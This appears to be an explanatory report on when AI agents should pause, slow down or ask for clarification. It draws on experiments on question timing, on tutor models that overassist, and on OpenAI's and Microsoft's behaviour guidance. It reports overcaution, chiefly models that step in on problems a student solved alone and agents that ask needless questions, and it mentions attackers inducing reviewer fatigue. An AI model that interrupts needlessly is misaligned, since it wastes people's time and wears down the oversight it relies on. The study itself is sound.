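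The formula also assumes that the human is equally careful every time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests make people less careful, until they approve by reflex. An agent that asks about trivial matters therefore makes its important questions less useful. Suppose an error is as bad as asking ten questions, and needless requests reduce a reviewer's accuracy from 98% to 80%. The expected harm from asking, including the reviewer's own mistakes, then rises from the equivalent of 1.2 questions to 3.

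An organisation can check for reviewer fatigue by seeing whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, one of the signs described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The paper's remedies include rotating reviewers between tasks and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful review. Attackers may try to cause fatigue, according to Google DeepMind research cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same document cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. These users may therefore still be overseeing an agent that asks them few questions.

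Finally, the agent may have a better option than either acting or asking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody needs a folder, and a wrong deletion is again as bad as four questions. Measured in questions, the expected loss is 1.6 from deleting the folder and 1 from asking. If archiving it takes the effort of 0.2 questions, plus another 0.5 if a colleague has to restore it, the expected loss is only 0.4. The threshold rule compares only deleting and asking, so an agent that followed it would interrupt somebody unnecessarily.

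## When in a task should a software agent pause, slow down or ask?

A threshold can set how sure an agent should be before it acts without asking, but it doesn't determine when in the task the agent should ask. An agent that asks at the start may ask about something it would have found out for itself a few steps later, and one that asks near the end may get the answer too late to use it.

### What an answer is worth as the work goes on

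Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), at the accountancy firm PwC, measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* using 84 tasks, each with a piece of information missing. The missing piece could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit to respect) or context.

In some runs the agent had the missing fact from the start, and in others it never got it. In the rest, a message from the user supplied the fact 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, separately from an agent's skill at noticing that it needs one. Four models made three attempts per condition, for a total of over 6,000 runs. A task counts as solved if at least one of the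 three attempts succeeded.

Gulati and colleagues start from a simple bound:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C is the *commitment*, the share of the work the agent has already done based on a guess about the missing fact. If a task takes 20 actions and six of them already assume a particular file format, C is 30%, and an answer about the format keeps at most 70% of its original value. Gulati and colleagues expected C to rise quickly for goals, which shape nearly every step, and more steadily for inputs, which affect only the steps that use the data.

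Their written definition divides by the number of actions taken so far. Taken literally, this would make an answer worthless after one action that depended on it, even with 19 still to come. The example above therefore divides by the planned total. The bound also assumes that an agent can't undo its work, which is often false for software.

The table shows the share of tasks solved on two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has tasks that take 6 to 20 actions and use real software tools. SWE-Bench Pro has code repair tasks that take up to 121 actions.

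| Benchmark and missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
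| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit had gone, and by 70% all of it had. In one task, the user wanted data in CSV, a plain spreadsheet format, but all the models produced JSON when they weren't told this. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

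The bound explains only part of this drop. Thirty percent of the way through a run, an agent can have committed at most 30% of the planned work, so an answer could still keep 70% of its value. The measured benefit from an answer at that point was 10 percentage points, a quarter of the 40 points gained by knowing the goal from the start. This is probably because each run passes or fails as a whole, so a single uncorrected step can ruin it.

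The drop also happened within very few actions, because on tasks this short the 10% point is the first or second action and the 30% point is the sixth at the latest. The goal row covers only 18 task-model pairs, so the fall from 78% to 50% represents a drop from 14 successes to 9.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input is worthwhile until about halfway through a task. An agent can often find an input without help, for instance by searching a database for the right table, so its early work is less likely to be wasted. But on MCP-Atlas the evidence for the halfway point is weak. Agents given an answer 30% or 50% of the way through succeeded in 36% of cases, compared with 33% for no answer, a difference of about one case in 28. Only an answer at 10% made much difference, recovering about half of the gap between no information and full information.

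### Late answers on longer tasks

According to the abstract, any answer that arrives after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. The detailed results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents succeeded in 68% of cases when given a constraint at the 90% point, compared with 56% without it, and late goals and inputs also helped. Even on MCP-Atlas, late goals were no worse than no answer, and the clearest harm came from inputs supplied at the 90% point. The body of the paper fits these results better than the abstract does, because it describes the benefit as falling gradually with no sharp cutoff.

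Late answers may have remained so much more useful in code repair because an agent can usually rewrite an edit to a program, so less of its work is committed. But some SWE-Bench Pro tasks take a model only one action, and for those all five answers arrived at the same moment, which makes late answers look better than they are. The separate message may also have been easier to notice than the same fact in a long set of instructions. That would explain why agents told about an input at 10% did better than agents told at the start, although chance could explain it too.

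The samples are small and overlap. On SWE-Bench Pro they total 88 task-model pairs, but 18 tasks and three models make only 54, so some pairs must count more than once. In the paper's significance test, giving an answer was better than giving none only up to the 30% point, and only for goals and constraints in tasks where the missing fact was essential. Early answers clearly help more on some tasks, but these percentages are not reliable enough to set an agent's schedule.

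Using a late answer can also make an agent's work worse. In TheAgentCompany, the third benchmark, which simulates office work, one task was to produce a budget report, but the instructions didn't mention that the figures should be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through sometimes introduced rounding errors while converting finished figures, and scored lower than agents that never learned it.

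Delay wastes effort even where it doesn't change the result. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of an agent's actions before it received the answer were ones a fully informed agent would not have taken. On TheAgentCompany, the share was zero when the answer came at 10% and 22% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because some of the extra actions were searches that gave the agent useful information.

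### When models choose the moment

Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether and when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with information missing, and a simulated user was available to answer questions. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude 50%.

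GPT-5.2 asked nothing in almost half of its sessions on tasks with missing information, so Gulati and colleagues' label for it, "over-clarifier", seems harsh. Some of the gaps were harmless, so asking every time would have been excessive, but the ask rate alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 asked too much. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%. Claude may have asked better questions or just been better at the tasks.

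The models' first questions seem late compared with the MCP-Atlas results for missing goals. On TheAgentCompany, however, it made no measurable difference when a missing goal was supplied, and even complete instructions raised success only from 12% to 20%. The sessions show that these models tended to ask near the middle of a task, but not how much this reduced their success. All three models have successors, and the HiL-Bench leaderboard suggests that newer agents notice missing information far more often.

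### The same models as tutors

These models do not always ask late. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models act as a teacher watching a student, a smaller language model, solve a problem. The student's written reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or step in with a message, but it could step in only once.

Two of the models in this experiment also took part in the free sessions run by Gulati and colleagues.

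| Model | Sessions with a question, as an agent | Average point of first question | Problems where it stepped in, as a teacher | Average point of stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 97–100% | 4–15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never | 37–86% | 35–46% |

The ranges cover mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. GPT-5.2 waited until nearly halfway through its own work to ask a question, but it usually interrupted a student within the first few lines. Besides the difference in role, an agent asks for information while a teacher gives it. Plausibly, a model told to teach treats speaking as its job, while one told to finish a task treats a question as a delay, but neither study tests this explanation.

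Many of the interruptions were false alarms. The student solved 70% of the mathematics problems without help, but GPT-5.2 stepped in on 97% of them. Across all subjects and models, stepping in corrected a wrong answer 25.5% of the time and made a right answer wrong 5.4% of the time. The help didn't reliably improve the student's results on related new problems.

Teo and colleagues compared when the models and 25 people chose to step in as a student worked on 30 brain teasers. The models stepped in 94% of the time, on average 24% of the way through, while the people stepped in 74% of the time, on average 74% of the way through. On the six teasers that the student would have solved alone, the models stepped in 72% of the time and the people 37% of the time.

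The people may have been patient partly because they could reveal more text by pressing a key but had to type a message to step in. Since the student failed 24 of the 30 teasers without help, a teacher who cared only about right answers had good reason to step in early. That reason doesn't apply to mathematics, where the student usually succeeded.

When the models could see the student's complete reasoning and whether the final answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of all problems instead of 90%, and on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. On average, they chose to step in 56% of the way through the reasoning instead of 18%. They could hold back when they knew the student didn't need help, but they still stepped in when they had little evidence. Telling them to step in only if it was truly necessary made little difference. Developers probably can't get an agent to ask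 at a better moment just by adding a line to its instructions.

### Slowing down without stopping

A software agent's safety depends on how much it can change, and how permanently, before somebody would notice a mistake. Slowing a car shortens its stopping distance, but an agent that only types more slowly is no safer, because it still makes the same changes.

Several ordinary working methods reduce this without a full stop.

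| Measure | Example | When it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before writing | Checking when anybody last opened a folder | Only a person knows the answer |
| Drafts | Saving an email without sending it | Nobody looks at the draft |
| Dry runs | Listing the files that a command would delete | The command also affects systems outside the preview |
| Reversible steps | Changing a copy of a program | Other people start using the copy |
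| Smaller batches | Updating 50 records, then checking them | The check can't detect the error |
| Continuing on unaffected parts | Writing one chapter while waiting for the data for another | Every part depends on the answer |

Batch size can work as graded caution in the strict sense. Suppose that at each record there is a small chance q of something going wrong, and that every later record is then also wrong until the next check. A check costs c and each wrong record costs w. With batches of b records, an error affects on average about half a batch, so the expected loss per record is roughly

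c/b + q·w·b/2

This is smallest when b = √(2c/(q·w)). If a check costs as much as five wrong records and the risk q is 1 in 4,000, the best batch size is 200 records. It falls to 100 records if the risk is 1 in 1,000, and to 50 if the risk is 1 in 250. The best batch size is inversely proportional to the square root of the risk, so quadrupling the risk halves it.

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Suppose a reply takes as long as eight actions. If the agent has eight actions' worth of work that doesn't depend on the answer, it can do that first and lose no time. If everything depends on the answer, it can work on its best guess. If that guess has a 70% chance of being right, the agent loses 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 actions on average, not counting the time to undo wrong actions, compared with eight if it waits. Guessing is still faster on average unless undoing eight wrong actions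 takes longer than about 19 actions, but it is a poor choice if any of the eight is irreversible.

An agent with a question should read first if reading is quick and might settle it. If the question remains open, the agent should ask before its first action that depends on the answer and is hard to undo. If it can tell at the start that only a person knows the answer, it should ask then and work on something else in the meantime.

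The work by Gulati and colleagues indirectly supports this order. Early actions in the office tasks, such as opening a browser and finding the right page, were useful whatever the user turned out to want, so an answer at 10% arrived before any work was wasted. Searching a database without knowing which table to use also helped, since it often led to the right one.

Neither the timing experiment nor the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show how much harm graded measures such as drafts, dry runs or smaller batches would prevent. In the timing experiment, the answers arrived whatever the agent did, and the other experiments offered only a choice between acting and escalating. A direct test could give agents the same incomplete tasks with and without a way to preview changes, and compare the permanent mistakes, the questions and the time taken. It would also need tasks with nothing missing,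 to measure the time and questions that the extra care adds when it is unnecessary.

### When stopping halfway does the most harm

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and helps shape their training, advises raising concerns before starting a task rather than abandoning it midway. This advice applies most strongly to tasks whose parts don't work on their own.

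Suppose an agent is moving a company's customers from an old billing system to a new one, and neither system can send correct bills while the customers are split between them. Completing a mistaken move would be as bad as asking 50 questions, and leaving the customers split would be as bad as asking 30. Halfway through, the agent comes to think there is a 20% chance that the move is a mistake.

| Choice halfway | Expected loss, in questions |
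|---|---|
| Finish the move | 10 |
| Stop and leave the customers split | 30 |
| Move everybody back, if that takes the effort of 5 questions | 5 |

Leaving the job half done is the worst of the three. If the agent can't undo what it has done, finishing is better than stopping unless the chance of a mistake exceeds 30/50, or 60%. Before the agent started, asking was worthwhile once that chance passed 1/50, or 2%. Doubt that justifies asking at the start may therefore not justify stopping midway. The agent can still send the question while it continues, in case the answer arrives before the move is complete.

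Deleting old folders is different, because each deletion is independent of the others. If an agent stops after deleting 12 of 30 folders, the other 18 remain intact, and stopping causes no additional harm. The agent should stop as soon as the doubt is serious enough to justify a question.

Programmers avoid harmful halfway states with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. An agent can do something similar by preparing a new billing system alongside the old one and switching every customer over in a single step at the end. It can then pause at any point before the switch without harming anybody, and the best time to ask for approval is just before the switch. Some tasks don't allow this. If an agent is sending 500 emails to customers and somebody objects after the first 200, it can't take those back, though it can ask for approval before sending the first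 one.

A preference for finishing is also dangerous if it leads the agent to ignore an order to stop. The table is only valid if the agent's estimates are right, and a person who interrupts the agent may know something it doesn't. When told to stop, the agent should do so, explain what state it has left things in, and offer to undo the work.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask for

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

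*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the spec's old and new texts and describes several rules relevant to pausing. If a request is ambiguous, the model should hedge by covering the different readings where it can. If it expects the person might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check with them. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. For example, an agent asked to send an angry email can point out that the sender may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the sender will eventually decide as if the sender had already decided it.

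The new Spec also lets users tell an agent to worry less about controlling and communicating side effects. The rule on this used to be root-level, which users can't override, but is now user-level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes an argument that it makes no practical difference. Under another passage, the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. An agent that mistakes a real task for a dry run may do something permanent.

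Microsoft's guidance is still a draft. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company published the 37-page document in September, and that it centres on human control and is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

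This is mostly consistent with Anthropic's advice about timing. A model that has to fail a task does less harm by failing early, so it should look for obstacles before it makes changes that depend on each other. The two can still conflict if an agent discovers halfway through a move that the rules forbid the remaining steps. Under Microsoft's draft, it would have to stop there, even though only some of the customers would have been moved. The harm then depends largely on whether the agent kept a way to undo the changes.

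A model may not behave as its written guidance says it should. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has published tests of how well its models comply, but these cover text-only interactions, and the company had not yet extended them to agents.

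GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's report on its tests of the coding model, discusses how to avoid destroying data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for clarification when it should. Avoiding destructive actions is easier to test, because a tester can check whether files were deleted. To judge a pause, a tester has to decide whether the question was necessary, whether the agent could have asked it sooner, and what state the work was in while it waited.
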